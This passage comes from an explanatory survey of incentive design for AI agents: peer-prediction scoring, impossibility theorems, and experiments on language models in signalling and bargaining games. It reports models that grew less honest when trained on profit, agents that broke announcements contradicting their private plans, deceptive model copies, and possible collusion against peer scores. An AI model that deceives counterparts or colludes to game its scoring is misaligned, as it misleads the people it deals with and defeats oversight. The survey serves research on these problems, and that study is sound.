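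Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds when agents can hide an ability but not fake one. They also generalize the test in the fee example to show which policies rewards can support. Under this test, swapping the actions meant for different cases must not raise the agents' total payoff.

Whether tests of ability help depends on how ability and bias are correlated. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can give more freedom to agents that pass harder tests. Weak agents can't pass and capable ones have no reason to fail, so the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would want to restrict the agents that pass, so capable agents would fail on purpose. The designer can then do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions. The paper also models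 interpretability, as reduced uncertainty about an agent's bias.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model to agents whose private information changes over time. Future permissions can then be used to reward honesty now.

### Scoring two agents against each other

If nobody ever learns the truth, the designer can score each report by how well it predicts another agent's report, a method called *peer prediction*. Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, which can be pictured as inspectors of a shipment. Half of all shipments are good. If the shipment is good, both agents see H. If it is bad, one agent sees H and the other sees L, and each is equally likely to see L. The human wants both agents to approve good shipments and reject bad ones, but each agent would rather approve everything.

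An agent that sees H should put a 2/3 chance on the other having seen H too, while an agent that sees L can be certain that the other saw H. The mechanism converts each report into the forecast of the other agent's report that the reported signal implies. It scores that forecast with a strictly proper rule, which is twice the probability the forecast gave to the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

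| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Report H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Report L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is truthful. An agent that saw H expects a score of (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 from reporting H and (2/3)(1) − (1/3)(1) = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that saw L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Reporting truthfully raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. To keep the agents' wish to approve from interfering, the mechanism subtracts their gain from approving and prohibits any action it didn't recommend, so the human gets the right decision every time.

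But the same scores allow an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. Suppose one agent says L and the other says H, whatever they see. The agent that says L earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching. The agent that says H earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching, so neither has a reason to change. The mechanism never receives two reports of H, so it rejects every shipment and is right half the time, no better than without inspectors.

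Truthful play gives each agent an average payoff of 2/3, so the agent that always says L prefers the uninformative equilibrium and its partner prefers the truthful one. Two copies of a model with identical instructions might have trouble deciding which should say L, but numbering them 1 and 2 in their instructions could settle it.

#### Collusion

If both agents always report H, each earns 7/9, which is more than the 2/3 they get from truth. This isn't an equilibrium in a single round, because either agent could switch to L and earn 1. In repeated play, an agent that switches gains 2/9 once, then loses 1/9 in every later round if the pair returns to truthful reports. The deal therefore holds if the discount factor is at least 2/3 and each agent can see what the other reported. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the desired outcome be an equilibrium, not necessarily the only one, and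 leave collusion to future work.

#### Unlimited rewards

Their general theorem shows that, with at least two agents, suitable scores can support any rule the agents are able to carry out, provided that agents with different private information also have different beliefs about each other. The scores may have to be very large, though, because the designer must multiply them by at least M/D. Here M is the most an agent can gain when its lie makes the mechanism subtract the wrong payoff, and D is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs.

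In the inspection example, the beliefs (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0) give a D of 2/9. If the two types instead assigned probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to the other agent seeing H, D would be 0.0008, and the multiplier would have to be 1,250 times M. Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited. That is plausible for a training reward, which is just a number, but not for an agent whose company cares about money.

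#### Known beliefs

The designer also has to know what each type believes. Under the scores in the table, an agent does better to report H if it thinks the chance that the other will report H is below 5/6, and L if it thinks the chance is above 5/6. The designer's estimates of these beliefs can therefore be somewhat wrong without doing harm, but an agent that saw H and puts the chance at 0.9 will report L.

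Han and colleagues show that a designer can start without this knowledge and learn the agents' beliefs over many rounds, while keeping truthful reports optimal with high probability. The total extra payment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. The agents must care only about the current round, because an agent that looked further ahead might misreport now to influence what the designer learns.

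#### A penalty for disagreement

Another scheme from Bergemann and colleagues has only one equilibrium. Two agents know the stock, and each places an order. One wants to order too much and the other too little by the same amount, but the designer doesn't know the amount or which agent is which. The designer fines both agents 4.5 times the squared difference between their orders. With biases of 0.12 and −0.12, each order ends up 0.012 away from the stock, and a heavier fine brings the orders closer to it. But the designer must know how the biases are related. If both agents wanted to order 0.12 too much, they would place identical orders and pay no fine.

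### Peer scores as a training reward

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Instead of relying on a designer who knows the agents' beliefs, they have a small model, the *expert*, estimate the probabilities. An answer A earns a score for how much it helps the expert predict another participant's answer B to the same question:

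log P(B given A) − log P(B).

If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. An answer that leaves the probability unchanged scores 0, and a misleading answer that lowers it scores below 0.

Under this rule, with an expert that knows the true odds, each shipment inspector would earn about 0.085 on average by reporting truthfully and nothing by always giving the same report. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, but neither agent prefers it. The paper's first theorem, a known result, states more generally that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average payoff.

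Models trained on different data are unlikely to share the same beliefs. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ if all participants and experts come from the same population, but it requires large groups. With four possible answers and moderate disagreement (the paper's two measures of variability sum to 2), about 1,470 participants and as many experts are enough, by its formula, to limit any gain from lying to less than 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

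The experiments used far fewer. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers. It also worked better than retraining with rewards from a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

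Peer scores also distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones better when the participants were much larger than the model evaluating them. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the evaluating model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

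Strong judges still have an advantage when available. In one test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. For peer scores, the correlation was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

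The effect of peer scores also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the scores penalized a single deceptive participant but favored deception when two or three were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better with deceptive majorities, though not consistently. The retraining experiment started with three honest copies out of four, so it doesn't show that peer scores would make a mostly deceptive group truthful.

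### Outcomes that no truthful scheme can reach

Some goals cannot be achieved under any rules. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers group choices among three or more options, without payments, where agents may rank the options in any order and any option can win. In that setting, telling the truth is best for every agent, whatever the others do, only if the rule lets a single agent decide. Albayaydh and Zhao cite the theorem as a reason not to expect too much from mechanism design in general.

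Suppose three agents vote on which of three warehouses, A, B or C, to use, and A wins ties. One agent votes for A and another for B. The third likes C best and A least. An honest vote for C would create a three-way tie, which A would win, so the third agent gets a better result by voting for B, which then wins.

The theorem does not apply to a second-price auction, because the auction uses payments and every bidder prefers to pay less. It also does not apply when agents' preferences are suitably restricted. If each of three agents has an ideal order size and always prefers orders closer to it, the buyer can ask for the ideals and use the middle one. With ideals of 20, 50 and 90, the order is 50, and the agent whose ideal is 90 cannot raise it by exaggerating. The theorem also does not rule out peer scoring, which makes truth an agent's best reply only if the other agents are truthful.

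#### Lost trades

Payments also have limits. Suppose a seller's agent knows its cost c and a buyer's agent knows its value v, each independently and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever v is above c, and trading in all those cases would yield an expected gain of 1/6. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mechanism can secure all of these trades if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes the trade.

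For truthful reports to be optimal and every worthwhile trade to go ahead, the buyer would have to pay the seller's cost, c, and the seller would have to receive the buyer's value, v. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.6, so someone else must contribute 0.2. The average subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. One version sets the price at (v + c)/3 + 1/6, using the reported numbers. A buyer with a value of 0.8 earns 0.151 on average by reporting 0.8, and 0.146 by reporting 0.7 or 0.9. The agents are truthful, but the mechanism rules out the 44 percent of worthwhile trades that have a gain below 1/4. Because these are the least valuable trades, the average gain falls only to 9/64, or 84 percent of what was possible.

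The loss arises because each side already knows its number when it decides whether to take part. If both companies signed a binding agreement before learning their numbers, a suitable mechanism could achieve the full gain without a subsidy. Similarly, a supplier may agree to be held to truthful reports before it has seen its stock.

### Agents that report through a proxy

Many AI agents act as proxies, taking part in the mechanism on behalf of a user who describes what they want. Even if the mechanism gives the agent no reason to lie, the user may have a reason to lie to the agent. Dube calculates the user's possible gain from lying as how much better for the user the best action that any description could produce is than the action an honest description produces. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when an honest description leads to the best action.

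In the earlier example, a user values a delivery slot at 30, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. If the user's agent bids whatever value the user reports, the user should report 30 in a second-price auction. If the winner instead pays its own bid, an honest report earns nothing, while a report of 15 wins 30 percent of the time and earns 4.5 on average. An agent that worked out the best bid from the user's report would remove the reason to lie, much as the revelation principle's mechanism does.

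Safety limits can create the same problem. Suppose the best bid is half of the user's true value, but the agent may bid at most 40 percent of the value the user reports. A user with a value of 30 can then get the preferred bid of 15 by reporting 37.5. Dube proves that if such a limit moves the agent away from the best action the user could have obtained, and some other report would still produce that action, then honesty is not optimal. Removing the action entirely can keep users honest, but they lose the better outcome.

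Dube also imposed a bid limit on language models from five providers and estimated what users could gain. With every model, users stood to gain more by inflating their reports than by reporting honestly. If a user does this, the agent may faithfully pass on what it was told and still give the receiver a false number.

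## Simulations of agents trained on their own payoffs

The proofs identify strategies that no agent would gain by abandoning, but most of them don't show how an agent would find those strategies. AI agents learn much of their behavior through training, which reinforces whatever earned a reward. Simulations can test whether such training leads agents to the equilibria in the proofs.

### Two learners without a language

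In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender (the supplier) and a receiver (the buyer) together on a small version of the stock problem. The stock has six possible levels (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the supplier can send any of six symbols, and the buyer can order any multiple of 0.1 up to 1. The payoffs are the usual squared losses. The symbols mean nothing at first, and each algorithm learns only from the payoffs it receives.

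For each stock level, the sender keeps an estimate of the payoff from sending each symbol. After each round, it moves the estimate for the symbol it sent one tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. For example, a payoff of −0.020 moves an estimate of −0.100 to −0.092. The sender usually picks the symbol with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and it does this less often over time. The receiver uses the same method to learn which order to place after each symbol. Neither algorithm can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds, so reputation plays no part.

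Condorelli and Furlan ran the simulation 1,000 times at each of 101 bias levels between 0 and 0.5. Every run converged, and most reached an equilibrium. At the few bias levels where runs did not reach one, an agent could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy.

With six levels, the half-gap rule implies that reporting the exact level truthfully is an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1. Applying the same reasoning to groups of levels gives the best equilibrium at each higher bias. The third column shows the fraction of the buyer's uncertainty that the message removes.

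| Bias | Levels that share a symbol in the best equilibrium | Information | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.56 | 0.0167 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.36 | 0.0367 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.25 | 0.0667 |
| Above 0.30 | all | 0 | 0.1167 |

The learners conveyed less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the best equilibrium or the second most informative one. They dropped to the second at biases where the sender was almost indifferent between the two. At a bias of 0.14, for example, a supplier with no stock wants an order of 0.14. In the three-group equilibrium, the honest symbol brings an order of 0, which is 0.14 too low, and the next symbol brings 0.3, which is 0.16 too high. The honest symbol still gives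 the supplier a higher payoff, but by only 0.006, compared with 0.03 at a bias of 0.10.

The learners told the exact truth only when the bias was close to zero, a narrower range than the half-gap rule suggests. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to the three-group pattern. More experimentation during training brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

The pattern held with three or nine stock levels, with other loss functions, and with more or fewer symbols, but not when low stock was more likely than high stock. In that version, at some biases, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, while the sender did better. This cannot happen in an exact equilibrium, because the receiver could always place the order that is best without any information. Condorelli and Furlan suspect it happens because several orders are sometimes equally good for the receiver,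 but they have no convincing explanation.

### A receiver that always keeps up

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) reached a different result by letting only the sender learn. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally.

When the two agents want the same thing, they learn to leave the babbling equilibrium. Suppose the supplier happens to send a symbol slightly more often when stock is high. The buyer responds with a slightly larger order, which benefits the supplier when stock really is high, so the supplier sends the symbol more often then. In simulations with 21 stock levels, agents that started from babbling captured at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. None reached full revelation, partly because some messages are experiments, which leads the buyer to discount all messages a little.

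Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender never settles on any equilibrium when its bias is larger than half the gap between levels. In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, suppliers with high stock used the same symbol, while those with less kept switching to symbols that suppliers with more stock were using. This is the escalating exaggeration described earlier. But because this buyer adjusts at once, it can still infer the stock almost exactly. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game.

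Two differences may explain why Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled into stable behavior and Calvano and colleagues' did not. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver also had to learn, and their agents gradually stopped experimenting, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sender always experiments a little. The favorable result also depends on the buyer knowing the supplier's current policy. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, and a buyer's agent is likely to be slow when it meets an unfamiliar model.

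### Neural networks that negotiate

Earlier studies used neural networks, and the first results were less encouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two networks divide a pool of items that each valued differently. Selfish agents that could exchange only symbols with no preset meaning mostly repeated a single symbol. They earned 75 percent of the best joint reward, compared with 77 percent when they couldn't communicate. When each agent was rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, exchanging symbols raised the joint reward from 95 to 99 percent of the best possible. Selfish agents learned to divide the items fairly when they could see each other's binding proposals.

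Cao and colleagues considered this failure consistent with Crawford and Sobel, but that theory rules out informative messages only when the bias is large enough. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) tested partial conflict in a game with a biased sender and states that lie on a circle. Their networks learned to communicate, and communicated more when their interests overlapped more.

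### Bargaining before training

Language models start with a shared language, so their messages can be literally false from the first round. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied pairs of models bargaining over ten cheap goods. In each round, both agents simultaneously name a price and send a message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If six rounds pass without a deal, both get nothing.

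Each agent has a limit, which is the highest price the buyer should pay or the lowest the seller should accept. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so some price always benefits both. Every agent knows its own limit. In the four conditions, both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither also knows the other's limit. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit knows only its range.

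Five off-the-shelf models played against copies of themselves, with 80 trials in each condition. GPT-5.2 then rated their honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means lying outright, 1 means making misleading but technically true claims, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being fully open even against the agent's own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 means ignoring the other agent's claims, 2 means evaluating them critically, and 4 means trusting them fully.

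The table covers the two conditions in which one side knows more. The shares are fractions of the gap between the two limits, so 0.5 is an equal split.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share | Honesty of informed seller, buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.09, 1.02 | 2.58, 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.04, 1.01 | 2.28, 2.61 |
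| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.20, 1.16 | 2.25, 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.13, 1.26 | 2.31, 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.25, 1.23 | 2.48, 2.69 |

The informed agents misled their uninformed opponents, who were slightly too trusting, but the uninformed side still got the better price with every model. Standard theory on similar bargaining games predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain.

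The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. A buyer that knows both limits would typically open at about $1.76. A buyer that knows only the range of the seller's possible limits would open near the bottom of that range, at about $1.38, which is below the seller's limit. About two thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the opponent's limit. These agents later made larger concessions but still ended up ahead. Informed agents facing uninformed opponents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more than when both sides were informed.

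Messages mattered less. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them from the GPT-5.2 trials, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by roughly half, while the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. Each model played only against itself, so a better bargainer might still have exploited the information.

### Training on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as an informed buyer or an informed seller against an untrained copy. The reward was the model's share of the gain, or zero if the negotiation failed. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which limit each update differently. The table shows the changes from the untrained model in the same bargaining scenarios. Prices are again fractions of the gap between the limits.

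| Trained agent | Method | Change in price | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Informed buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Informed seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Informed seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Before training, informed agents scored about 2 for honesty, meaning they withheld information but usually did not lie. After training, the CISPO seller scored about 1.3, although the reward had no term for deception. The model trained only on goods costing $1 to $10, but honesty also fell in tests with goods costing up to $10,000.

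The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on a typical deal. Any buyer can avoid such a loss by refusing to pay more than its limit, so part of the seller's profit came from facing a weak buyer. The seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower.

The evidence that training on profit reduced honesty is stronger than the evidence that dishonest messages caused the extra profit. Without messages, the CISPO seller still got high prices when it closed a deal, but it closed only 30 percent of negotiations instead of 76 percent. The CISPO buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage, while the GRPO buyer's price barely changed.

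#### Training both sides together

In another version, a single model learned both roles by playing against itself. The results favored the seller, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. With an informed buyer and an uninformed seller, training with CISPO reduced the total gain from 0.900 to 0.831 of what was possible. The largest loss when the trained model played both sides was about 0.08. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' summary gives a loss of up to 0.14, but their detailed results show that this occurred when the jointly trained seller faced an untrained buyer.

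These losses were avoidable. Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, some trades are inevitably lost when the two sides' ranges overlap, but here the ranges meet at only one point. An uninformed agent selling rice could always offer $2.10, knowing the buyer would gain by accepting.

Joint training also made sellers less honest without making buyers more skeptical. When each side knew only its own limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 under GRPO and 0.43 under CISPO, while the buyer's credulity score rose by about 0.15. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call the result an equilibrium, but unlike Condorelli and Furlan, they didn't measure how much either side could gain by changing its strategy.

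#### How far to trust the honesty scores

A second model, GLM 5.2, also rated every trial. The two judges ranked the study's 16 experiments in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98, but often disagreed about whether a misleading claim was an outright lie. One of the researchers also rated 20 trials, most of them chosen because the judges disagreed, and gave the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27 percent of the time. It is therefore more certain that honesty fell than how much it fell. The result also comes from a single small model with step-by-step reasoning turned off, in negotiations that did not affect later ones.

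### What the payoff rewards

In both designs, training moved agents toward behavior that earned higher payoffs, but only the supplier's payoff rewarded informative messages. A supplier with a small bias loses when the buyer has to guess, so it gains by revealing roughly how much it has. Two agents haggling over rice both want a deal, but whatever one gains on the price, the other loses. An agent rarely gets a better price by revealing its limit, though it sometimes gets one by making a false claim.

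The designs also measure different things. Condorelli and Furlan's symbols have no fixed meaning, so they can be informative or uninformative but never false. The bargaining study's honesty scores mostly measure whether an agent's claims are true or misleading. That study's untrained opponents also could not learn to discount what they heard, so a lie that worked once could keep working throughout training.

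Other studies suggest that the effect of rewarding success on honesty varies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on messages that simulated audiences preferred, while instructing the models to stay truthful. With one training method, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent for Qwen and from 2.28 to 2.41 percent for Llama. The trained Qwen model's pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.08 percent of the time, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no benefit. In a social media task, the same method raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.66 to 3.97 percent but lowered Llama's from 7.78 to 6.64 percent.

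Studies of bargaining skill often leave out honesty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer and rewarded it for the money it saved. Its opening offers were at first close to its budget, which in effect revealed the budget to the seller. It then learned to open much lower, went through a period of failed negotiations, and finally learned to persuade. The main measures cover prices, completed deals and budget violations, but not whether the persuasive claims were true. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that training on example negotiations roughly doubled a model's share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but lost some of the gain.

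Training can also reward honesty directly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning toward honest outcomes made a model lie less often. In one matched example, the trained model issued a customer's card refund without making a false claim. Unlike a reward based only on price, a reward for honesty requires a way to recognize dishonest behavior during training.

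## Tests of language models prompted with conflicting interests

Payoffs changed the trained agents' behavior through training. Many deployed agents instead get their goal from a prompt, and several studies have tested what language models report when the prompt gives them a reason to mislead.

### The Crawford–Sobel game in a prompt

Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models mostly reported the state plus their bias. They tested eight models with five biases and three prompt wordings: one neutral, one instructing the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stating that honesty was important. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Including follow-up tests, the researchers collected 39,569 messages.

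The table compares the models against the most informative equilibrium. Informativeness is the share of uncertainty about the state that a message removes, with states sorted into 20 equal bins. The informativeness averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

| Bias b | Models' informativeness | Equilibrium informativeness | Models' median loss | Equilibrium loss |
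|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

As the theory predicts, the models' messages became less informative when the bias rose, but at a bias of 0.12 they still conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

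With no bias, the models reported the exact state. With a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.50 would typically send "0.62", which is false, but a receiver that knows the model adds its bias can work out the state. A sender that always added its bias would score close to 1, so some messages at the larger biases must have followed another pattern. Adding the bias is not an equilibrium, as with the supplier's agent that adds 10 units to get a larger order.

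### Why revealing everything paid

The models nevertheless lost much less than they would have in equilibrium. The study's statistical receiver undid the exaggeration, so a model that added its bias to its report lost only about the square of that bias, or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12. It would have lost 0.0496 if it had reported only which equilibrium interval the state lay in.

Because the receiver refits itself to each sender, the sender is in effect committed to its usual way of reporting, and a sender that can commit in this game would choose to reveal everything. If the receiver had instead kept a fixed correction of 0.12, a model that switched to adding 0.24 would have lost nothing. The experiment therefore left out the incentive that makes full revelation fail in theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the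 sender, and they propose testing that next.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The models may have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has at each positive bias. The reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models never did so in more than 0.5 percent of theirs. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of all seven intervals to six decimal places.

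Following the hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect with this receiver.

In a control test, the researchers told the models to use two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number in 9 to 35 percent of its messages and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9". Gemini could evidently sometimes find the equilibrium without being given the correct number, whereas GPT-5.5 may have been producing a partition for whatever number it was given. But Gemini may have remembered the formula, which is standard and probably appears in its training data.

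The original analysis missed these results. Its software took the first number in each message as the sender's figure, so "Interval 7" became 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 became 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's messages stated a correct interval, but the software reported only two intervals and an informativeness of 0.17. With this error corrected, it found six intervals and an informativeness of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value. Another part of the analysis penalized extra intervals so heavily that it could not have found more than two in any data.

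In the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, a decoder that relied only on a numerical summary of each message's meaning could not recover the value of a number such as "0.0592", and it classified nearly complete revelation as babbling. They caught the error by searching the messages for correct intervals without using a statistical model. Anyone who uses software to judge how informative an agent's messages are risks the same error.

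### A cost of lying, or a request for the action it wants

Training may have given the models something like a cost of lying, which could explain why the typical message adds exactly b to the truth. In the earlier model of lying costs, a sender with cost k adds b/k, so adding b corresponds to k = 1.

This explanation requires several coincidences. Models from different companies would all need the same cost, and a prompt that stresses honesty should raise it and shrink the exaggeration, which did not happen. The models would also have to expect the receiver to correct for their exaggeration. If a sender with cost k expects the receiver to believe its figure, it minimizes

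(m − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²,

and adds only b/(1 + k). With a k of 1 and a bias of 0.12, that is 0.06. A sender that expects to be believed adds the full 0.12 only if lying costs it nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the models name the action they want. If so, they would add exactly b to the state at every bias and under every wording. The payoff-maximizing prompt states that the model wants an action close to the state plus b. None of the prompts mentions whether the receiver knows the bias, so a model could reasonably expect the receiver to follow its number. The message "0.62" might also be a recommendation rather than a lie.

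The second explanation fits the results better, but the study was not designed to distinguish between them. A follow-up could tell the models that the receiver will take their figure at face value. A sender with a k of 1 would then halve its exaggeration, while one that names the action it wants would not change its message.

### People also reveal too much

Human senders do something similar. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003; journal version 2006), pairs of people played a version with five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and actions from 1 to 9. As the bias rose from 0.5 to 4, senders conveyed less and receivers relied on them less, as predicted. But the messages were still informative at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium.

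For example, when senders with a bias of 4 sent the message "5", the average state was 3.25, whereas it would have been 5 if the messages had carried no information. The state was 1 in 44 percent of these cases, and a sender in state 1 with that bias wants the action 5. In another 29 percent, the state was 5.

Cai and Wang sorted about three quarters of their subjects into types. Some senders told the truth, and others named the action they wanted, as the language models did. Some receivers believed what they read, and others subtracted the bias. Other types reasoned more steps ahead. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess revelation among Taiwanese subjects.

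Human senders are a mixture of types, so a receiver can't tell whether "5" comes from a truthful sender or from one asking for 5, and this limits how much it can learn. The models mostly followed a single rule, which made their messages easier to decode. But in a market with several kinds of agents, the buyer might not know which rule the supplier's agent follows.

People's excess honesty seems to come mainly from what they expect the receiver to do. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) used a game in which the sender knows whether a color is blue or green. In equilibrium, the sender's message gives the receiver no information. Two people shared each role and exchanged advice, which let the researchers see their reasoning. Most senders who told the truth were making their best choice given their beliefs about the receiver, but those beliefs often differed from the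 ones equilibrium requires. Truthfulness in a separate task with no receiver predicted little about truthfulness in the game.

Such behavior can last. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of these experiments, describes one in which senders could recommend actions. Most senders began by recommending the action that was best for them, and receivers kept following recommendations that went against their own interests. In the last five of 40 rounds of one version of the game, players were still communicating in a way that no equilibrium allows.

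### Announcing one action and taking another

An agent's private information may also be its intended action. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in six games, each played by groups of five agents for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group as cheap talk, and then chose its real action.

The table covers groups in which all five agents were the same model. The first figure is the percentage of announcements that agents broke. The figure in parentheses, calculated from the study's results, is the percentage of those broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

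| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half the agents go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch too much | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Someone must volunteer or everyone loses | 29 (4.5) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
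| Players contribute to a pool that everyone shares | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| The lowest effort in the group sets the reward | 15 (76) | 0 (–) | 25 (75) |

Across all 18 combinations, agents broke about half of their announcements, and 79 percent of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's private plan. In the combinations where agents broke the most announcements, nearly all of the broken ones contradicted the plan.

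No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude ranged from 0 to 62 percent, GPT-5.2 from 15 to 97, and Llama from 10 to 99. Shi and colleagues write that a single model ranged from 0 to 98.6 percent, but in their detailed results the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's.

The plans are limited evidence of intent because the model wrote them on request, and they may not reflect the process behind its choice. The prompts also repeated each agent's plan before it announced and before it acted, which probably made it more likely to follow the plan. The first prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

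#### False announcements and their effects

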